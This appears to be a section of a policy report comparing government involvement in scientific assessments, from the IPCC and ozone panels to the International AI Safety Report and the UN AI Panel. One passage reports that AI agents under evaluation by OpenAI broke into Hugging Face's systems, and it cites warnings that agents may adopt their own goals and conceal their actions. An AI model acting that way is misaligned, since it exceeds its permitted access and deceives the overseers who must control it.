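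The IPCC announced that it could now continue work on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that the announcement was "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief had also heard that the decision covers work only up to the next plenary and postpones other important milestones.

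Governments put off deciding the schedule until the plenary in Singapore in March 2027. In April 2026, Skea had warned that the IPCC could publish all three volumes by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026.

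## Other ways to involve governments in scientific assessments

Governments can take part in a scientific assessment without negotiating its wording. They can choose the questions, nominate or appoint the experts, comment on drafts, and decide among themselves how to respond to a report they cannot change. International bodies give governments different combinations of these powers. Governments have the least control over the text of reports from the ozone treaty's science panel, whose authors finish their own summary, and the most over those from the IPCC and the biodiversity platform IPBES.

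### The ozone panels

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The treaty requires them to reassess its controls at least every four years using expert advice. According to *Assessment Panels*, a page by the treaty's secretariat, UNEP began organising that advice in 1988 with four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The last two soon merged.

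Governments set the outline of the first ozone reports in their terms of reference (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Annex VI*). The science panel had to write four chapters (an introduction, polar ozone, global trends and model predictions) and a ten-page executive summary that policymakers could understand. Its chairmen then chose the authors and prepared the summary themselves. The terms do not include government approval of the text.

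Governments were to negotiate a separate document, in which a working group of treaty members would combine the four panels' reports and draft recommendations on the treaty's controls. A government that disliked a finding could oppose it there, but others could still quote the panel's own summary. The IPCC's summary has to serve as both the experts' account and the governments' agreement, so a delegation that does not want to endorse a finding has to get it softened or removed.

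The Montreal Protocol's science panel has kept control of its summary. According to the *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, four co-chairs plan the scope and choose the authors, with advice from an international group of researchers. Several reviewers comment on each chapter by mail. Scientists then agree on the conclusions and finish the executive summary at a week-long panel review. The review lasts about as long as an IPCC approval session, but the debate is among scientists rather than government delegates. Governments can still influence which subjects the reports cover. In a 2019 decision listed by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, they suggested areas of focus for the 2022 reports, about three years before the reports came out.

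Governments have more say over the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, they nominate and appoint its 18 to 22 members, for up to four years at a time, and set its tasks. About half the members should come from developing countries. But current government representatives under the treaty may not serve, and members must not accept instructions from governments or companies. The experts write their reports by consensus among themselves and must reflect minority views.

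Specialist committees do much of the detailed work. The panel reviews their reports and may attach comments, but it can make only editorial or factual corrections that the committee's chairs accept. The governments' working group cannot change the reports.

The technology panel's independence comes with some secrecy. The panel admits no observers, and only its members and people they designate may see drafts. Members must disclose possible conflicts of interest every year, including any significant advice they give a government on carrying out the treaty. The ozone rules keep government delegates off the panel, which also avoids the gap in the InterAcademy review's advice on conflicts of interest at the IPCC.

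The panel can also work quickly. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP reports*, it updates governments every year and sets up temporary groups, which rarely last more than a year, to answer particular requests. Its annual report must now also explain how it follows the rules on nominating members. Governments have good reason to watch who writes the report, since they cannot edit it.

### The radiation committee

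Governments are more closely involved with the text of reports from the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The UN General Assembly founded the committee in 1955, amid widespread alarm about fallout from nuclear weapons tests, partly to deflect calls for an immediate end to testing. It now has 31 member states, and each sends a scientist as its representative, usually with several advisers.

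The committee meets every year in Vienna and chooses its subjects within its mandate from the General Assembly. A small secretariat recruits experts to write drafts. The national delegations then question the drafts, often over several sessions, and approve the final reports by consensus. The General Assembly debates the reports but does not rewrite them.

Government representatives approve UNSCEAR's text, but they are specialists in subjects such as radiation physics and medicine. Unlike many IPCC delegates, few of them have a treaty to negotiate the following month. But the arrangement depends on governments sending scientists and not interfering with their work. Representatives can receive instructions from their governments, which the rules of the ozone technology panel forbid. Most countries also have no seat on the committee, so it offers them little of the participation that Bert Bolin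 thought the IPCC needed to win the trust of developing countries.

UNSCEAR is no faster than the ozone science panel. It decided to assess the Fukushima nuclear accident in May 2011, two months after it happened, and published the report, with contributions from more than 80 experts, in April 2014. UNSCEAR has considerable influence because the organisations that recommend radiation safety limits rely on its estimates of doses and risks. This is some evidence that ministries will use findings their diplomats have not negotiated, although radiation regulators are a small and technical audience.

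### The biodiversity platform

Writers disagree about whether governments approve IPBES summaries with less scrutiny than IPCC summaries, but the written rules do not suggest that they do. The procedures IPBES adopted in 2015 define approval as "detailed, line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus". The rules for chapters and synthesis reports also closely follow the IPCC's.

IPBES gives governments more control than the IPCC in some respects. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, a group of scientists elected by the member governments, selects the authors. At least 80 per cent of them must be government nominees, while the rest may be nominated by scientific organisations and other non-government bodies. The IPCC sets no such quota. Summaries of IPBES's regional assessments are also approved first by the region's governments and then by all members.

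Governments also decide which subjects IPBES takes up. They and others submit requests, the expert panel and the Bureau rank them, and the plenary chooses. IPBES also has lighter products, such as technical papers, which authors finalise with the expert panel without government approval. These products may explain part of the disagreement, but they are not the summaries that ministers read.

Approval could still be easier at IPBES in practice. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) points out that the IPCC has a clear link to one climate convention, whereas IPBES serves a cluster of biodiversity treaties. Delegates have less reason to fight over a sentence if they expect no single negotiation to depend on it. The rules alone can't settle the question. That would take a comparison of IPBES drafts with approved texts, like the one Mach and colleagues made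 for the IPCC.

An IPBES report takes roughly three years or more. The plenary commissioned the global assessment in 2016 and approved its summary in 2019 (IPBES, *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report*, 2019). A later assessment of the links among biodiversity, water, food and health ran from June 2021 to December 2024. IPBES also has a fast-track procedure for urgent subjects. It shortens the planning stage and drops the expert-only round of review, but governments still approve the summary line by line.

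The need for consensus has not stopped IPBES from working. According to IISD's *IPBES launches business and biodiversity assessment*, the platform released that assessment and its summary at its 12th plenary and commissioned work to prepare for decisions on its future at the next plenary.

### A chemicals panel without rules

In June 2025, governments meeting in Punta del Este, Uruguay, founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. Its plenary of governments decides the work programme and endorses the reports. A committee of experts will help to define the scope of each report and select its authors. Governments nominate the committee's members and the plenary elects them, according to *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), a paper by two participants from the Royal Society of Chemistry. The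 draft procedures for clearing reports went forward with some passages still in dispute, so it is not yet settled whether governments will approve the summaries line by line.

The founders spent much of the week debating how to make decisions. Some wanted to allow a vote as a last resort, so that a few members could not block decisions by withholding consensus. Others replied that voting on science would undermine the panel's legitimacy. They agreed to require consensus on matters of substance and allow votes on procedure. The same distinction might have helped the IPCC with its timetable.

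The new panel could not use its voting rule at its first plenary, in Geneva, because it had not yet adopted its rules of procedure. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), delegates never formally adopted an agenda and had agreed on only 12 of the 50 rules in the second reading when time ran out. Colombia proposed borrowing the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the week. Many members supported this, but Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia (speaking for the Asia-Pacific group) and others opposed it. Russia was determined to avoid a vote that its candidate for an Eastern European seat on the Bureau might lose.

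Governments elected a chair and most of the Bureau, but could not agree on a trust fund, the location of the secretariat, or the date of another session. They had not yet discussed the expert committee in any detail, or any scientific findings. Some delegates likened the meeting to a funeral and others to a circus. One observer thought first assessments in 2030 would be very ambitious.

Chair Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez convened informal talks on the rules in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026, with 90 members present, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*. The first plenary has not yet resumed. The panel's difficulties are better evidence of how hard it is to found an intergovernmental body when members distrust each other than of how approval works, because the panel has not reached approval.

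### Advice for a panel on antimicrobial resistance

In September 2024, governments at the UN General Assembly called for an independent panel on antimicrobial resistance, which occurs when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. Hughes and colleagues drew two main lessons for the panel from the IPCC. It should involve the people who will have to act on its findings, starting at the design stage, and it should make sure that poorer countries can participate meaningfully.

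Hughes and colleagues argue that the panel's parent organisation matters because it affects which ministry will handle the work in each country. Most of the IPCC's national contacts work in environment or climate departments or weather services, and not all of them have the authority to involve the rest of their government. Antibiotic resistance concerns farms as well as hospitals, so a panel that dealt only with health ministries could easily miss the officials responsible for antibiotics in livestock. Hughes and colleagues also suggest seeking nominations of authors and reviewers through scientific networks in poorer countries, because published research and its authors are concentrated in rich ones.

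They are more ambivalent about the link to negotiations. A panel whose reports feed directly into collective decisions can hold governments to an agreed body of evidence, but it also brings the negotiators' disputes into the assessment. Their consultations did not settle whether the new panel needs an approved summary. Some participants preferred to let authors decide the final text after government review, which would place the panel between the ozone panels and the IPCC in how much it involves governments.

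### What the ozone treaty achieved without approval

Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter in the same Cambridge volume as Skodvin's, quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, saying in 2009 that governments had approved the report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". Christopher Field and Vicente Barros, who led the 2014 report on impacts, said that approval sessions create shared ownership, which they called a key contribution to the influence of IPCC reports.

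If governments needed that kind of ownership before they would use a finding, the ozone panels should have had little effect. But governments tightened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly after receiving the panels' reports:

- In 1987, before the panels existed, the treaty required only a halving of CFC use by the end of the century.
- In London in 1990, after the first reports, governments agreed to end it in developed countries by 2000.
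- In Copenhagen in 1992, after the second round, they moved that date to 1996 and added more chemicals.
- In 2007 they speeded up the end of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons that had replaced many CFCs.
- In Kigali in 2016 they agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate.

The sequence does not prove that the panels caused these decisions. Measurements over Antarctica had linked the ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs by early 1988, and governments might have acted on the published research alone. The treaty's secretariat credits the panels with helping members reach informed decisions, but it has an interest in saying so. IISD, which reports on the negotiations from outside, also describes the panels as providing the foundation for the talks. At a minimum, governments were willing to negotiate expensive controls using advice they had not edited.

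Those who think climate assessments need government approval have several replies, the most persuasive of which is that CFCs were easier to give up than fossil fuels. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, promised in March 1988 to stop. Whole economies run on fossil fuels, and some states depend on exporting them. A minister who can phase out a chemical at modest cost has little reason to dispute the science behind the decision, which explains why the governments that fight hardest in IPCC sessions had no similar motive in ozone meetings.

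The second objection, that substitutes were available, is only partly right, because industry had no commercial replacement for several important uses when governments signed the treaty. The technology panel's original task was to explore every option for phasing out CFCs in refrigeration, foams, solvents and aerosols, so its advice helped governments learn what was possible. Its members' expertise was probably more useful to a negotiator than a sentence that all governments had agreed on.

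The panels' subjects were not always narrow. The science panel had a much smaller subject than the IPCC, with three substantive chapters in its first outline. But the economics panel's outline covered costs, policy scenarios, and the effects of financing and technology transfer, which are close to the subjects that governments cut from the IPCC's 2014 summary. The technology panel still advises on money. Before governments decide how much rich countries should pay into the fund that helps developing countries comply, a task force of the panel studies how much is needed. IISD reports that the study for 2024–2026 was to lay the groundwork for that negotiation. Governments let the experts finish their estimate before settling on about $965 million, a small sum compared with what they argue over in climate talks.

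That fund, created in 1990, is also relevant to the argument about trust. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to help pay for the change. Neither had line-by-line control over the panels' summaries. The treaty's voting rules may have helped too. If all efforts at consensus fail, a large majority can tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. Members have always reached agreement without a vote, but a government that holds out knows it could be outvoted.

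Governments can therefore use scientific advice without having approved it. The ozone record cannot show whether approval helps when action is expensive and powerful exporters object, because nobody has tried the ozone design on such a problem. Slow progress on climate is also weak evidence against approved summaries, because the problem is hard enough to explain it regardless of what the summaries contain.

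The bodies that already work appear below in rough order of government control over the text, followed by the two newer panels.

| Body | Who sets the questions | Who picks the authors | Who settles the summary or final text | Time for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone science panel | Governments suggest a focus; co-chairs plan the report | Co-chairs, with advice from researchers | Scientists | About three years for the 2022 round |
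| Ozone technology panel | Governments | Governments appoint the panel; committee chairs appoint most other experts | The experts, by consensus | Yearly updates, with a full report every four years |
| UNSCEAR | Member states' scientists, under a UN mandate | The secretariat recruits the drafters | Member states' scientists, by consensus | About three years for Fukushima |
| IPCC | Governments | Bureau, partly from government nominations | Governments, line by line, with authors present | Five to seven years or more for a full assessment |
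| IPBES | Governments, from ranked requests | Elected expert panel, at least 80% from government nominations | Governments, line by line, with authors present | Three to three and a half years |
| Chemicals panel | Governments, with advice from an expert committee | Expert committee | Governments endorse reports; the method is undecided | No reports yet |
| Antimicrobial resistance panel, as Hughes and colleagues advise | Experts and those who must act, together | Nominations should reach beyond governments | Some of those consulted would leave it to authors | No figure proposed |

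## How governments take part in the two international AI assessments

Governments help choose people for both international assessments of AI, but they cannot change the wording of either. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). The two assessments differ in whether governments see a draft and in what happens when a government disagrees.

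### Advisers without a veto

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and an interim version came out six months later. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) credits 75 experts, including an Expert Advisory Panel to which 30 countries, the European Union and the UN each nominated one member. Some nominees were academics and others were serving officials. Canada and Britain named their chief scientific advisers, the United States named a Commerce Department official, and Japan named someone from the Sony Group.

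The advisers helped shape the report's scope and later commented on the full draft. Bengio and the secretariat tried to get them to agree, and any who still disagreed could have their views printed at the back. Only the views of Ciarán Seoighe, of Science Foundation Ireland, appear there. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did, which would weaken the report's effect on them. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and he called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

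This resembles what Principle 10 lets the IPCC do. The writers kept their text, and readers could see who objected and why. But printing an objection did not oblige the writers to act on it later. Seoighe had asked for a broader report, but in 2026 the writers narrowed it, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN AI Panel. The 2026 edition still has chapters on manipulation and human autonomy, which meet some of his request.

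Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writing team had full discretion over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts. Government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a combined draft. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". A disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

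### Which governments backed the 2026 report

Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and Britain, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. So did the EU, the UN and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Every country that took part in 2024 is on the list except the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still listed 30 countries in a November 2025 update.

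Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are unclear. The 2026 edition has no section for differing views, so readers can tell that the US government did not back it only by noticing that its name is missing. They know more about Ireland's 2024 complaint over tone than about why the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, withheld its support. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did review the 2026 draft.

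An objection at an IPCC session could have delayed publication or changed the text, but the American refusal did neither. It did somewhat weaken the report's claim to address all the governments that matter. Bengio said that the wider the consensus around the world, the better.

The support of the other 29 governments is also weaker than IPCC approval. Each nominated an adviser, but the disclaimer leaves each government free to reject any finding. A diplomat could not quote a sentence from the report to Saudi Arabia and say that its government had agreed to it, as the Maldives tried to do with the IPCC's 1.5°C report in Katowice.

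Ministers can state their governments' views in a foreword without asking the scientists to adopt them, though so far only a few governments have had this opportunity. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI each wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, which India showcased at its AI summit that February. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power for developing countries.

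The British government has more practical influence over the International AI Safety Report than any other government. The Crown owns the copyright, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplies nine of the 14 people in the secretariat. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, supplies the other five. In 2024 Bengio wrote that the British government had agreed to the writers' "complete independence". The writers' freedom depends heavily on one government keeping that promise, whereas the IPCC's rules bind all its members.

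### The negotiations over the UN AI Panel

Governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create the UN AI Panel, then had to negotiate how it would work. Tony Oweke describes those talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

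By his account, the developing countries wanted a light link between governments and the Panel, so that governments could guide its administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating the experts. The richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the Panel. Both sides agreed more readily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. They also wanted to limit the UN's role to administrative and logistical help, because UN agencies compete with each other for mandates and money on AI.

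Oweke spoke for one of the two sides and gives little detail about the richer countries' reasons. The role he says developing countries wanted, guiding how a panel runs, is much smaller than approving its text, and nothing in his account suggests they asked to go through the findings line by line. Their wish for a larger part in nominations recalls Bert Bolin's case for involving governments in the IPCC.

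The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted by consensus on 26 August, creates a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need, and must not address military uses of AI. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

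Governments' one regular channel to the Panel is the General Assembly, where the co-chairs report up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The resolution does not require the Panel to act on those views, and it does not provide for governments to review drafts or approve reports.

The resolution also does not set rules for how the Panel should write a report, review it, or handle disagreement among its members. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on fuller principles and settled for a vague text. The Panel's own leaders therefore have to write these rules, whereas the plenary of governments does so at the IPCC and IPBES. This gap in the text gives the leaders a lot of freedom. The resolution does not forbid governments to approve the reports. The plainest statement on this point is in the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel, which describes the Panel's findings as "not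 subject to UN review or approval".

### Choosing the 40 members

Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and the UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 candidates. The resolution required him to give "due consideration" to government nominees but set no quota for them, whereas IPBES does.

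That left the General Assembly to appoint the list as a whole. Such appointments often need no vote, but the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 of the UN's 193 members voted in favour in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 did not record a vote.

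The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and urged the UN to return its focus to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to an Associated Press story in the Inquirer, the delegate also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members, and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Panel had not yet written anything, so these were objections to its existence and to how its members, two of whom are American, were chosen.

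Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a large state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. Members who serve "in a personal capacity" can promise to set aside their governments' interests, but other governments may not believe them.

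Governments that voted in favour used the debate to say what they wanted from the Panel. China asked it to treat help for countries that lack AI expertise as a core issue, and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. The British delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. This was a sensible way to fill the gap in the resolution without giving governments control over the procedures.

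### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Its first report was due in time for a conference in early July. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They wrote the report in three months and published it on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

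Governments did not approve the text. The Panel claims full responsibility for it and "full discretion" over what went in. Each member had promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Three staff from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on matters of substance. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says governments had not wanted to give it that job. The resolution calls for the Secretary-General to draw staff from the whole UN system but does not bar any office from leading.

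The Panel describes its meetings in some detail but mentions no outside review. It probably had little choice, since it had three months to prepare its preliminary report. It presents that report as a basis for wider consultation with external experts later. The Safety Report's writers, by contrast, sent drafts to specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups before publication.

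The Panel says the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden object that this obscures the disagreements the Panel has a mandate to document. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. The researchers want the Panel to state what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions.

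The criticism is fair, although the Panel did list questions that it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to higher productivity across an economy. The list does not show where members disagreed about whether the evidence was clear, which readers would need to know to judge how broad the consensus was.

Several people besides Bengio have had roles in both assessments. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2024, now sits on the UN AI Panel. So do Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee among the Safety Report's advisers in 2024. The Panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report several times and adopts its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must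 act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two assessments as confirmation by two separate teams.

### Geneva and what follows in 2027

Guterres introduced the preliminary report with the co-chairs at a press briefing, and the Panel then took it to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international forum on AI where all 193 UN members have a seat alongside companies, academics and civil society.

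For the Dialogue in Geneva, the resolution provides for a presentation of the Panel's report, thematic discussions, and a summary drafted by the two co-chairs. It does not provide for governments to accept, welcome or note the findings. This spares the Panel a dispute like the one in Katowice. But it also means that a government's silence in Geneva does not count as agreement, and the Panel cannot claim the buy-in that IPCC acceptance gives to a full report.

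The Panel produced its next publication much faster than the IPCC has produced any of its own. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. They distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with future systems.

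The Panel's brief appeared as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. It reached governments while they were still discussing the incident, but no government or outside reviewer had a formal chance to catch mistakes before it was published. UNSCEAR's report on Fukushima took far longer but went through far more checking.

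The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). It will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments will negotiate a different text there. The Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult them on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, and the Panel's report will stay as its members wrote it. The ozone treaty began with a similar division between the scientific report and the negotiated text.

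Governments will have their best chance to change the Panel when they review the Global Digital Compact, also planned for 2027. The resolution lets the General Assembly decide then whether and how the Panel's terms continue. Developing countries could renew their demand for a link to governments, and any government that disliked the first reports could ask for a say in later ones. Knowing this could make the Panel's members cautious as they write. The Panel has also offered to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and to accept new tasks from governments, so governments may gain more influence over its subjects without changing the resolution.

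| What governments can do | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the subjects | Advise on scope through their nominees | Set the broad mandate; suggest tasks, which the Panel has said it is ready to take on |
| Choose people | Each nominates one adviser | Nominate candidates, then vote on the Secretary-General's list |
| Comment on a draft | Yes, through their nominees | No formal round of comments |
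| Change the wording | No | No |
| Have a disagreement printed | Their nominees could in 2024 | The resolution makes no provision |
| Change or leave the arrangement | Stop supporting it, as the United States did | Revise the terms at the 2027 review |

Governments formally have more influence over the Safety Report's drafts than over the UN AI Panel's, but through the General Assembly they have more power over the Panel's future. A country outside the 29 has no nominee and cannot comment on the Safety Report as a government. Every UN member can speak to the Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly, but only before the experts start writing or after they finish.

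### Independence from companies

The Safety Report's organisers have become more open to involving companies. In 2024 Bengio kept private-sector representatives from contributing, to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee came from Sony. He acknowledged that companies had driven most recent advances and did much of the research on risk, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. By 2026, 18 companies were reviewing the draft. They could comment on passages about their own products, but the writers made the final decisions.

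Both assessments also rely on research by the companies they assess, because outsiders often cannot test the most capable models as thoroughly. The interim Safety Report put an asterisk next to each reference that an AI company had published and each preprint with at least half its authors at such a company. The asterisks let readers see how much of the evidence for a claim came from an interested party.

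Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN AI Panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, then relied on developers' evidence without explaining how it had corrected for this. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, gives the example of the report's passage on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. The passage cites two Anthropic pages and an article by Mozilla, which had worked with Anthropic on the project. The report's reference list includes all three. Company evidence may be accurate, and in this case little else may have existed, but readers needed a warning about where it came from.

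Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. He doubts that the Panel can shield its experts from the industry's influence, and notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own researchers' unfavourable findings. Members promise not to take instructions from any source, including their employers and governments, but this cannot remove the ordinary reluctance to criticise an employer or the habit of seeing a problem as one's colleagues do. Excluding company researchers would deprive the Panel of expertise, however, since few other people have worked on the largest models.

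The resolution requires every candidate to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and every member to keep the disclosure up to date. It does not say who examines the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member must step back from a subject. By July 2026 the Panel had published no declarations for individual members, according to Tucker and colleagues. They set out how other bodies handle this:

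- The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

The resolution does not provide for a public register of declarations or a committee. Outsiders therefore have less reassurance about the UN AI Panel than about the IPCC, although the IPCC does not publish declarations either.

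The Panel's funding raises the same problem. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be public, and the preliminary report names the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. It does not give the amount of each contribution, the split between money and in-kind help, or any conditions attached. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that donors captured the Panel. Their article appeared in Tech Policy Press, whose editors disclosed that they have also received money from the Omidyar Network.

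On 25 September, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident, the British news outlet Byline Times made a more serious allegation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the Panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The allegation rests on the outlet's own investigation. An acknowledged conflict is a good reason to demand safeguards, but it does not show that the donors' money changed any of the Panel's findings.

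The Panel's publications do not suggest that it went easy on OpenAI. In its September brief, the Panel said that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. But the Panel could also be biased in other ways. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the preliminary report gave more space to catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems than to the everyday harms of existing ones, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the Panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its topics.

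The UN could settle some of these doubts without a new investigation, because it has the disclosures candidates had to submit with their nominations and knows what each donor gave.

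## Would line-by-line approval work for AI?

Governments set up a UN panel on AI whose text they cannot change. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) had instead recommended that scientists and policymakers write the UN's report together, "in a manner similar to the IPCC". The paper drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and an Oxford research group on AI governance ran in July 2024.

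Anyone who wants to copy line-by-line approval for AI has to defend five claims:

- Governments need a shared picture of what AI can do and what harm it causes.
- They will rely on that picture only if they have helped to approve it.
- They can afford to wait for the approval.
- The evidence is public, so authors can defend every line in front of delegates.
- No small group of states has both the strongest interest in changing the text and the power to block it.

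### A shared picture

The need for a common account is the easiest claim to defend, because many governments could not form a reliable view of AI alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. But governments can make important policy without consulting scientists at all, as Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who co-wrote the United Nations University brief that credits line-by-line approval with securing buy-in, therefore goes too far when she writes in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that technical consensus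 is "a necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI.

It is harder to say what a single picture would contain. Fournier-Tombs notes that a country with little AI has little AI risk, and that governments keen on innovation may tolerate more of it. The Panel's evidence on jobs shows how much countries can differ. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Both findings may be correct. In an approval session, every delegation would have a reason to ask for its own country's data, and a paragraph listing all of it would not be useful. A shared picture of what AI systems can do and who builds them is more realistic than one of their effects on work.

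Fournier-Tombs suggests that governments could also be involved by supplying evidence. Countries could assess their own AI risks to a common standard and report the results, as they already do on epidemics for the World Health Organization. This would give them a stake in the report before anyone drafted it. She warns that national reports vary in quality and often arrive late. Governments can also be wrong about their own countries, as when a Dutch agency misinformed the IPCC about how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level.

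### Relying on a text they did not approve

Governments repeatedly tightened the ozone treaty on advice they had never edited, so they evidently do not need to approve findings before using them. Pouget and colleagues make a more careful argument for approval. They think good science alone does not win political acceptance, and that officials who work through a text with scientists use what they learn in other negotiations and in policy at home. That benefit comes from taking part, and governments would get much of it by reviewing drafts.

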